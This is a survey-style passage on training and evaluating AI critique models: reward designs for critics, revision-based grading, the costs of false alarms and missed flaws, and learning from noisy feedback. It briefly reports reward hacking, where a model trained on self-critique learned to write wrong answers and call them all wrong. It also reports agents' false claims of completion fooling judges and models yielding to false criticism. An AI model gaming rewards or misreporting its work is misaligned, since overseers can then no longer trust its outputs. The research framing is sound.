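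This may also explain why training did not make Xie and colleagues' critic avoid suggesting changes. Only 8% of the CodeContests programs were correct before revision, so there were few working programs to break, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model solves 66% of GSM8K problems unaided. The trained critic prompted larger rewrites than the untrained one.

*ReCrit* (2026) gives each of the four possible outcomes of a revision its own weight. It penalizes spoiling a right answer and, less heavily, leaving a wrong answer wrong. Adjusting the weights changes when a critic gains by objecting, but the scheme still rewards a correct verdict only indirectly.

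### Verdicts first, then revisions

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic receives only an outcome reward. In the second, the reward is

reward = revision is right + β × verdict is right

minus a penalty for straying from the critic that the first stage produced. (The paper gives β as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.) The results below are for 7-billion-parameter models. Each pair of figures shows the percentage of answers that were right after revision, then the percentage of verdicts that were right.

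| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8, 67.6 | 78.8, 79.4 | 59.5, 68.7 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 53.9, 71.4 | 81.4, 83.4 | 65.0, 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4, 85.2 | 87.7, 90.4 | 65.8, 78.1 |

With the 3-billion-parameter critic, 44.2% of revised answers and 66.5% of verdicts on MATH were right after imitation. The first stage raised these to 45.9% and 78.7%, and the second to 48.6% and 82.8%. Much better verdicts therefore improved the revisions only slightly until the critic also trained on revisions. Changing this procedure lowered the accuracy of revised answers only a little, to 47.6% when the first stage was skipped and to 47.3% when the verdict reward and the penalty were dropped from the second.

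*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same gap between judging answers correctly and giving useful advice. A critic trained by imitation judged 80.6% of answers to the AIME 2025 competition problems correctly, yet its critiques raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many critiques located an error but then offered vague suggestions or repeated the question. Training the critic with reinforcement learning on its verdicts raised the score to 18.5%, and adding a revision reward raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger reasoning model of the same size, the revision reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered the scores on two other benchmarks. The reward may help less when the reviser can work out a correction from an objection alone.

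### Counting how many revisions succeed

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a critic can reach the right verdict by luck. The training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a critic that guesses is right half the time. The same model writes both the answers and the critiques. A *first-order rollout* samples several answers to a question, and a *second-order rollout* samples several critiques of one answer.

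To tell lucky verdicts from useful critiques, they have the model revise the answer n times with each critique and count the k revisions that are right. The critique earns 0.7 for a right verdict, plus 0.7 × k/n if it called the answer wrong or 0.1 × k/n if it called the answer right. They used n = 1, which gives these totals:

| Original answer | Critic's verdict | Revision is right | Revision is wrong |
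|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | "Right" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | "Right" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | "Wrong" | 0.7 | 0 |

The first row shows the method working as intended, since a lucky objection with useless advice receives half the reward of one that leads to a correction. The last row shows a weakness, since a false alarm receives 0.7 if the reviser ignores it and keeps the right answer. Tang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding revisions only when the original answer was wrong and the critic said so.

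On MATH-500, the extra reward improved both the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and its verdicts, whether the model trained on answers and critiques together or on critiques alone. The paper shows these gains only in charts. Its main table covers a different comparison, in which critiques earn only the outcome reward. There, training on both tasks averaged 59.3% correct answers, compared with 56.7% for training on answers alone. It also gave 78.6% correct verdicts, compared with 73.8% for training on critiques alone.

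A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique's quality. If a critique leads to a right answer 60% of the time, grading it by one revision gives it no credit 40% of the time. With 16 revisions, the measured rate would typically fall within about 12 points of the true one, but generating them would take 16 times as much compute.

When the experiments rewarded only critiques and had the model criticise its own fresh answers, the model appeared to learn to cheat by writing wrong answers, which is easy, and then calling every answer wrong. Using a fixed set of answers prevented this.

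### When no test can check the revision

For summaries or advice, another model has to decide whether the revision is better, so this method still needs a trustworthy grader. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Critic-RM, sample five revisions for each critique in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*. A judge compares each revision with the original response in both orders, and the critique's reward is the share of comparisons the revisions win, with ties counting as half a win.

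They tested the method on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic, revisions won 70.8% of comparisons before training and 81.1% after. Training on a judge's preferences between critiques gave only 72.3%, which supports grading the revision instead of the critique. But revising without a critique gave 72.6%, so the untrained critic's critiques had not improved the revisions.

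The judge may also overlook the improvements that a critique makes possible. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in model answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, and had models revise them with and without feedback. They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error. When a large model wrote the revisions, a stronger judge preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. A critic trained on such verdicts would get little credit for corrections that the model failed to make without feedback.

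When answers are scored on a scale, a gain from 0.90 to 0.95 may be harder to achieve than one from 0.10 to 0.15. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) therefore weights each small gain at score s by 1/(1 − s + η), where η is a small constant. If η is ignored, the first gain counts about 12 times as much as the second. The weighting encourages a critic to look for subtle flaws in good answers, but it also magnifies a judge's errors on those answers.

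### Separating the critic from the reviser

A revision depends on both the critic and the reviser, so its success may be weak evidence of the critique's quality. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, a large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. Feedback on the same errors therefore raised the share fixed by 9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 35 points for Qwen3-8B.

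Critique-RL reports that a reasoning model answered 21.6% of TheoremQA questions correctly alone and 29.0% after critiques from a critic trained with Xie and colleagues' method. Only 21.3% of that critic's verdicts were right, about what it would have scored by approving every answer. Critique-RL's own critic was right in 51.1% of its verdicts, but the reasoning model's score after revision was only 1.4 points higher than with the other critic. The reasoning model may have improved mostly because it had a second attempt.

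The opposite failure occurs when a reviser can't use good advice. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback from a critic that had the right answer. The models improved but levelled off below the score they could have reached by using the feedback fully. For two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an automatic review attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the benchmark, to the model not using clear and accurate feedback. A reward based on revision would have given those critiques no credit. Different models got stuck on different questions, so averaging over several revisers should give a fairer grade.

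A critique can also score well by giving away the answer. "The saving is $34" could let a reviser correct the Netflix problem without the critique explaining the missing word "each". Such leaks don't always help, since supplying the final answer made no difference in the Critique-GRPO experiment. They are also hard to define for short facts, because a sound critique of the date error should say "The article has March", which gives away the answer.

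Several controls help to separate these cases.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The reviser would have succeeded anyway | Have it revise the same answer equally often with no critique |
| Any objection would have prompted a better attempt | Use a critique of a different answer |
| The reviser can't use good advice | Give it a critique known to be sound, and try other revisers |
| The critique gave away the answer | Mask the answer, or supply the answer without the reasons |

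Saunders and colleagues used the first control in 2022 and compared revisions with the best of eight fresh answers. In *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark that grades critiques by the corrections they lead to, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so a high score could reflect skill at either. Jiang and colleagues masked final answers in the feedback, and Tang and colleagues removed from their training data any critiques that risked leaking the solution. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) penalises leaks during training. Its helper model rewrites questions and loses reward if the rewriting makes the right answer much easier for another model to predict. The same penalty could apply to critics, though it would also penalise the remark about March.

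Subtracting the reviser's success rate without a critique gives a fairer measure of the critic, but it doesn't change how critiques compare within a GRPO group, because they all concern the same answer and the same amount is subtracted from each reward. Choosing answers that the reviser rarely fixes without a critique is more useful for training. If the reviser nearly always succeeds, all the critiques in most groups get the same reward, and an occasional chance failure heavily penalizes a critique that may have been good.

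Researchers can also assess the critiques directly. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference solutions and had it assess 600 critiques that had turned wrong answers into right ones. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality, so a successful revision was good evidence of a good critique in that setting. However, they did not check how many good critiques had failed to produce a right answer.

Even a perfectly controlled test measures whether a critique is useful, not whether it is true. The false remark about the vote count might lead the reviser to reread the article and correct the wrong month. A developer who wants only a better summary can reward that critique, but it would mislead a person who relied on it to judge the original summary.

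## How much inaccurate critiques harm graders and learners

A critic can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a reported flaw that the output does not have, and a *missed flaw* is a real flaw that the critique does not report. The remark that Summary B of the council article gets the vote count wrong makes both errors, because the count is right and the remark misses the error in the date. Even good critics make such errors. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers but also reported more bugs that did not exist. The harm depends on how common real flaws are and on how the grader or policy uses the critique.

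### Counting a critic's errors

Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are flawed, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 24 flawed outputs and 14 sound ones, and misses 6 flawed ones. A grader that follows every critique makes 6 + 14 = 20 mistakes. A grader that ignores the critic and marks every output as sound makes 30, so this critic helps. If the critic flagged 50% of the sound outputs, it would raise 35 false alarms, and a grader that followed it would make 41 mistakes.

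Believing a critic's accusations reduces the number of mistakes only if most of the accusations are true. If 30 of 100 outputs are flawed and the critic catches 24 of them, believing it does more harm than good once it wrongly accuses more than 24 of the 70 sound outputs, or 34%. That limit falls as the outputs improve. If only 10 of the 100 outputs are flawed, the original critic catches 8, misses 2 and raises 18 false alarms. Believing it leads to 20 mistakes, while calling everything sound leads to 10. The same critic can therefore help early in a policy's training and do harm later, even if its error rates never change.

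A grader that knows the critic's error rates can avoid this problem by discounting the accusations. Bayes' rule gives the right discount:

odds that an accused output is flawed = odds before the accusation × (share of flawed outputs accused / share of sound outputs accused)

Before the accusation, the odds of a flaw are 30 to 70, or 0.43. An accusation from the original critic multiplies them by 80/20 = 4, which raises the probability of a flaw to 63%, so the grader should believe it. An accusation from the critic that wrongly accuses 50% of sound outputs multiplies them by only 80/50 = 1.6, which raises the probability to 41%, so the grader should still call the output sound. The grader then makes 30 mistakes, the same as with no critic. On average, a grader that applies this rule with the correct rates never does worse than one that ignores the critic.

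The less accurate critic is still somewhat useful. Of the 41 outputs it does not flag, only 6 (15%) are flawed. A grader that reports probabilities would therefore score these outputs above the flagged ones, and GRPO uses only relative scores. The critic becomes useless when it flags sound and flawed outputs at the same rate.

Counting mistakes also weights them equally. When verdicts serve as rewards, accepting a wrong output often does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does three times as much harm, ignoring the critic causes 30 × 3 = 90 units of harm, while believing even the critic with 50% false accusations causes 6 × 3 + 35 = 53.

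### Errors that several critics share

Three critics with the original error rates can do much better than one if they err independently. Their majority vote catches about 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags about 10% of the sound outputs, which reduces the grader's mistakes from 20 to 10. But if all three make the same errors, the grader still makes 20 mistakes.

A grader that wrongly treats such critics as independent also becomes overconfident. After three accusations, it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4 three times and arrives at a 96% probability, although the true probability is still 63%.

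Models can share errors because they learned from similar data or because the same cue misleads them all. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that built DeCert, found a strong example among judges of computer-using agents. It tested 27 vision-language models on 1,019 recordings of agents doing tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people had labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges tended to accept failed runs as successes, and they relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. On 284 especially hard recordings, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%. If most judges accept an agent's false claim to have finished, a majority vote will accept it too. These judges gave verdicts rather than written critiques, but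 a critic that relied on the agent's account would miss the same flaws.

### Six critics of different quality

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* directly tests how the choice of critic affects a grader, although its models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers trained scalar reward models on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Each reward model read an answer and another model's critique of it, then scored the answer. The same critic wrote the critiques for both training and testing.

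The researchers repeated this with six critics and three starting models. LLaMA2-7B and Command-35B were base models with no preference training. Command R was a version of Command-35B already trained on a large amount of preference data.

The table gives accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code. Precision is the share of a critic's statements that an automatic check marked as factual. The check used GPT-4's critiques as its reference, so GPT-4 Turbo has no precision score.

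| Critic | Precision | LLaMA2-7B grader | Command-35B grader | Command R grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 63% | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 69% | 66.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 71% | 66.8% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Command R | 71% | 58.8% | 78.7% | 87.9% |
| Command R+ | 77% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

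Strong critics helped both graders. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the smaller grader's accuracy by about 20 points and the larger one's by about 13. The weakest critic lowered the smaller grader's accuracy by 11 points, to below chance, even though nearly two-thirds of its statements passed the factuality check. The same critic raised the larger grader's accuracy by two points, perhaps because that grader was better at ignoring bad remarks.

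Every critic lowered the reasoning accuracy of the grader built on Command R. Critiques from Command R+ lowered it the most, although that critic had the highest measured precision, so false statements can't be the whole explanation. The researchers point out that Command R already had strong preference judgment, which left less for critiques to add. That would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss of almost 18 points. Another possible cause is that adding critiques changed the kind of text the grader had to score, and 5,000 pairs were too few for it to adjust. Critiques still helped this grader with trick questions. Those from GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on them from 73.9% to 82.5%.

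The average gains are probably smaller than the paper states. It reports that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the RewardBench averages of the two base-model graders by 16 and 14 points, but the category scores imply gains of about 8 and 11. The graders were also weak without critiques. All three chose the better answer in fewer than 40% of ordinary chat pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### How many preference labels a critique is worth

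The same paper estimates how many plain pairs it takes to match 5,000 pairs with critiques, using graders built on the 35-billion-parameter base model.

| Critic for 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs with similar accuracy | Plain pairs per pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat | About 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | About 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | More than 200,000 | More than 40 |

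This exchange rate counts only human labels. Each pair also needs two critiques, and the grader needs a new critique for every output it scores later. Part of the benefit may come from the critic's own opinion of which answer is better. To test this, the researchers had Command R+ score the answers itself from 0 to 10. It chose correctly in only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, far less often than the graders that read its critiques. However, it often gave both answers the same score, and ties counted as mistakes, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

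The advantage of critiques shrinks as labels accumulate. Critiques from Command R+ clearly helped with 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, but with 200,000 pairs the graders with and without them had similar overall accuracy, though critiques still helped on trick questions. With enough labels, a grader apparently learns much of what it would gain from a moderately good critic. A better critic may remain useful as labels accumulate, since a grader trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques.

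The experiment can't isolate the effect of false statements, because better critics also notice more and explain what they notice more clearly. The researchers also did not train a policy with any of these graders.

More recent work on images and video also found that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the critique it reads. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter grader that writes a critique and then gives a score. Their strictest measure counts a set of answers as correct only if the grader ranks every pair correctly. A grader trained without critiques scored around 50%. Learning to write critiques from people's brief comments improved this by 5%, and learning from versions that GPT-4o had expanded improved it by 17%. When the grader read people's critiques during the test instead of its own, it scored about 90%. This last score is probably too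 high, because the annotators who wrote the critiques also set the rankings, and their comments may reveal which answer they preferred.

### Training a policy on unreliable feedback

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most encouraging result on noisy feedback, using a training method called RICOL. After the policy attempts a task in a simulated world, another model comments on each action based on what happened next. RICOL compares the probability of each possible action with and without the comment, much as SDPO does for tokens, and trains the policy towards the probabilities with the comment.

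The researchers tested RICOL's tolerance for errors in BabyAI, a small grid world in which the policy must reach a named object. They replaced the written comments with fixed instructions for the policy to keep or change its action, then reversed some at random. RICOL still learned well when only 70% of the instructions were correct.

Averaging could explain much of this. If all messages push equally hard, with 70% pushing the right way and 30% the wrong way, the average push is in the right direction but 40% as strong as with perfect feedback. Randomly reversing preference labels likewise shrinks the gaps between rewards without changing their order.

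The researchers credit a limit on the size of each update. RICOL does not train the policy all the way to the probabilities with the comment. Its target is a mixture:

target probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 − α) × (probability with the comment)^α

Suppose two actions are equally likely, and a mistaken comment raises the probability of the wrong one to 90%. If α is 0.5, the target for the wrong action is 75%, which leaves a smaller error for later comments to correct. The noise experiment varied only the accuracy of the messages, so it doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

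Written critiques from a weak model are a harder test, because their errors aren't random. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics with feedback from four models. They compared their method, also called MulFeRL, with three methods described earlier. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. GRPO without feedback scored 61.2.

| Source of feedback | SDPO | Feedback modeling | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
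|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| The policy before training | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 68.4 |

With the weakest source of critiques, the three older methods finished about three points below GRPO, which uses no critiques. MulFeRL matched GRPO with that source and beat it with every better one.

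MulFeRL limits the harm a bad critique can do. It requests feedback only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, then gives the policy up to two more rounds of attempts. If only some of the new attempts are correct, it uses GRPO to train on the contrast between the correct and incorrect ones. If all of them are correct, it trains the policy to prefer them to the failed ones. If none are correct, it leaves the policy unchanged, so a misleading critique that produces no correct answer only wastes computation.

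This can't be the whole explanation, because Critique-GRPO also checks whether its revisions are correct. MulFeRL generates more attempts, and its developers may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods. Weak models also write vaguer critiques, so the lower scores may result from missing information as well as false claims.

### Revising an answer after bad advice

Li and colleagues also planted errors in the feedback, but only after training. Each model received one round of feedback and revised its answer. The critique argued for a wrong verdict in one condition and contained a corrupted diagnosis of the solution in another. The table shows the same eight-benchmark average for the 4-billion-parameter models.

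| Feedback | Trained with GRPO | Trained with Critique-GRPO | Trained with MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Correct verdict only | 62.7 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Critique for a wrong verdict | 58.7 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| Corrupted diagnosis | – | – | 67.0 |
| Full critique, uncorrupted | 64.8 | 67.1 | 72.1 |

The average loss was only two to three points, even though every verdict in the third row was wrong. The GRPO model lost ten points on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require known theorems, but less than one on MATH-500.

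For the MulFeRL model, an uncorrupted critique added 3.7 points and a critique for a wrong verdict removed 2.2. If the overall effect were the weighted average of these two, the gains and losses would cancel when about 37% of the critiques were uncorrupted. This estimate is rough because real critiques often mix true and false remarks.

How a model receives feedback also matters. MulFeRL places the critique in a marked slot at the start of the model's reasoning. A version trained without the slot lost 2.9 points after a critique for a wrong verdict.

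In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested genuine critiques from another judge model. Three models answered requests from chat benchmarks, then revised their answers using critiques from either RISE-Judge, an existing 7-billion-parameter judge, or the paper's own judge of the same size. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Model revising its answers | Original answers | After RISE-Judge's critiques | After CompassJudger-2's critiques |
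|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

RISE-Judge's critiques lowered six of the nine benchmark scores, while CompassJudger-2's raised all nine. A developer might not have expected this from RewardBench alone, where RISE-Judge gave the right verdict 88.2% of the time and CompassJudger-2 91.0%. The gap was much wider on the harder comparisons in JudgeBench, where RISE-Judge was right 40.5% of the time and CompassJudger-2 63.1%.

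Its training as a judge may also have weakened its general abilities. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 44.2%, compared with 73.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CompassJudger-2, whose training included general instructions, scored 74.5%. The revision test did not include revisions made without a critique, and the researchers did not count false statements. Its results therefore support the claim that poor critiques can make answers worse, but they don't identify which errors caused the harm.

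### Models that accept false criticism

Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, found that models often give up right answers after reading false criticism. The researchers added a confident but wrong hint from a user to 500 school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of six models fell by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Some models worked out the right answer and then replaced it with the user's.

A second model, the auditor, then criticised each solution without knowing the right answer. It was supposed to check only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that property fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. The auditor praised the calculation but, because of the hint, suggested that a setup fee might be missing. Claude then invented a fee that brought the total to the hinted $11,403.

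Criticism did more damage on questions about cause and effect, such as whether two things are related only because a third causes both. After reading the auditor's critiques, five models abandoned 21% to 32% of the answers they had originally got right. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved by 9.7 and 8.0 points overall, because they started with many wrong answers and corrected enough of them. The other three models showed no clear overall change.

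Forceful wording made some models more compliant but not more accurate. On the causal questions, an authoritative tone raised GPT-3.5's rate of abandoning right answers by 14.8 percentage points and led to no additional corrections. But on the mathematics problems, a firm tone worked better than a polite one, apparently because it helped models override the user's wrong hint.

These rates are uncertain. When Chang and Geng had GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o assess the same responses, the measured rate at which Claude abandoned right answers rose from 17.1% to 33.3%. All the models that received criticism date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may resist it better.

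Models can also change too little in response to criticism. About half of the errors that the auditor detected on the causal questions remained after revision, and Jiang and colleagues likewise found that models often failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Making a model more resistant to criticism in general would therefore protect right answers but leave more wrong ones in place.

### Which errors average out

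RICOL tolerated wrong messages, while inaccurate critiques caused losses elsewhere, because the errors were of different kinds. RICOL's errors were random, and correct messages outnumbered them over many attempts at similar situations. A weak critic that misunderstands a theorem will tend to misjudge every solution that uses it, and more feedback from that critic will only reinforce the mistake. Xu and colleagues' guarantees for learning from text cover random errors but not systematic ones.

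Averaging also needs many critiques. A policy in training receives thousands, while a model revising one answer may receive only one. Feedback that is 70% accurate could therefore be good enough for training but still make many individual answers worse.

A wrong message to keep or change an action also gives the policy very little to copy. A written critique can contain a false fact, such as the invented setup fee, and the revision may build on it. Even a true remark can mislead if it is about a different attempt. In the RICOL paper, a model predicted an expert's actions 7.2% more accurately with comments on the same attempt than with comments on another one.

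The consequences of a false alarm and a missed flaw depend on how the developer uses the critique:

| Use of the critique | False alarm | Missed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| To set the reward for an output | A good output loses reward | The policy learns to repeat the flaw |
| To guide a revision that a reliable test checks | The policy wastes an attempt | The policy gets no help with the correction |
| To guide a revision that nothing checks | A right answer may become wrong | A wrong answer stays wrong |
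| As text for the policy to predict | The policy learns a false claim | The policy learns to overlook the flaw |

A reliable test therefore protects mainly against false alarms, because it can't tell the policy about a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

### Reducing the damage

One remedy is to keep false critiques out of the early stages of a grader's training. Zhang and colleagues, who built MM-RLHF, trained their grader to score answers accompanied by human critiques, to avoid noise from the grader's own early critiques. GPT-4o had expanded the human critiques under instructions not to add new claims. The drawback, already seen in Ankner and colleagues' experiment, is that training doesn't expose the grader to its own mistaken critiques. A developer could start with reference critiques and move to the grader's own once they are reasonably accurate.

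Another remedy is to limit how much the policy learns from any one judgment, as RICOL does. The MM-RLHF project uses a related rule for DPO. For each pair, it adjusts λ, the weight in the DPO loss, according to the gap δ between the grader's scores for the two answers:

λ for the pair = λ₀ × (1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ)))

Here λ₀ is the usual weight, w sets the largest possible increase, and k controls how quickly the weight rises with the gap. With w = 0.5 and k = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.05 λ₀, and a gap of 3 gives 1.48 λ₀. No pair's weight can exceed 1.5 λ₀, so one extreme score can't dominate the training.

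This rule gives confident judgments extra weight but never reduces a doubtful one below the usual weight. It also depends on the grader's confidence being justified, because a convincing false critique could produce a large gap and so give a mistake extra weight.

Checking accusations before using them deals with false alarms more directly. Suppose a second model confirms 90% of true accusations and 30% of false ones. For the critic that wrongly accused half of the 70 sound outputs, this check would keep about 22 of the 24 true accusations and 10 or 11 of the 35 false ones. A grader that relied only on the confirmed accusations would make about 19 mistakes instead of 41. The check can't recover the 6 flaws the critic missed, and it would help much less if the second model confirmed most of the false accusations.

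To discount a critic properly, a developer has to measure its error rates on outputs whose flaws are already known, from planted errors or an expert audit. With 100 sound outputs, the developer could estimate a false-alarm rate of 20% to within about 8 percentage points. The developer would have to repeat the measurement as the policy changes, because new outputs contain different flaws. With outdated rates, a grader could give the critic too much weight and grade less accurately than it would have without the critiques.
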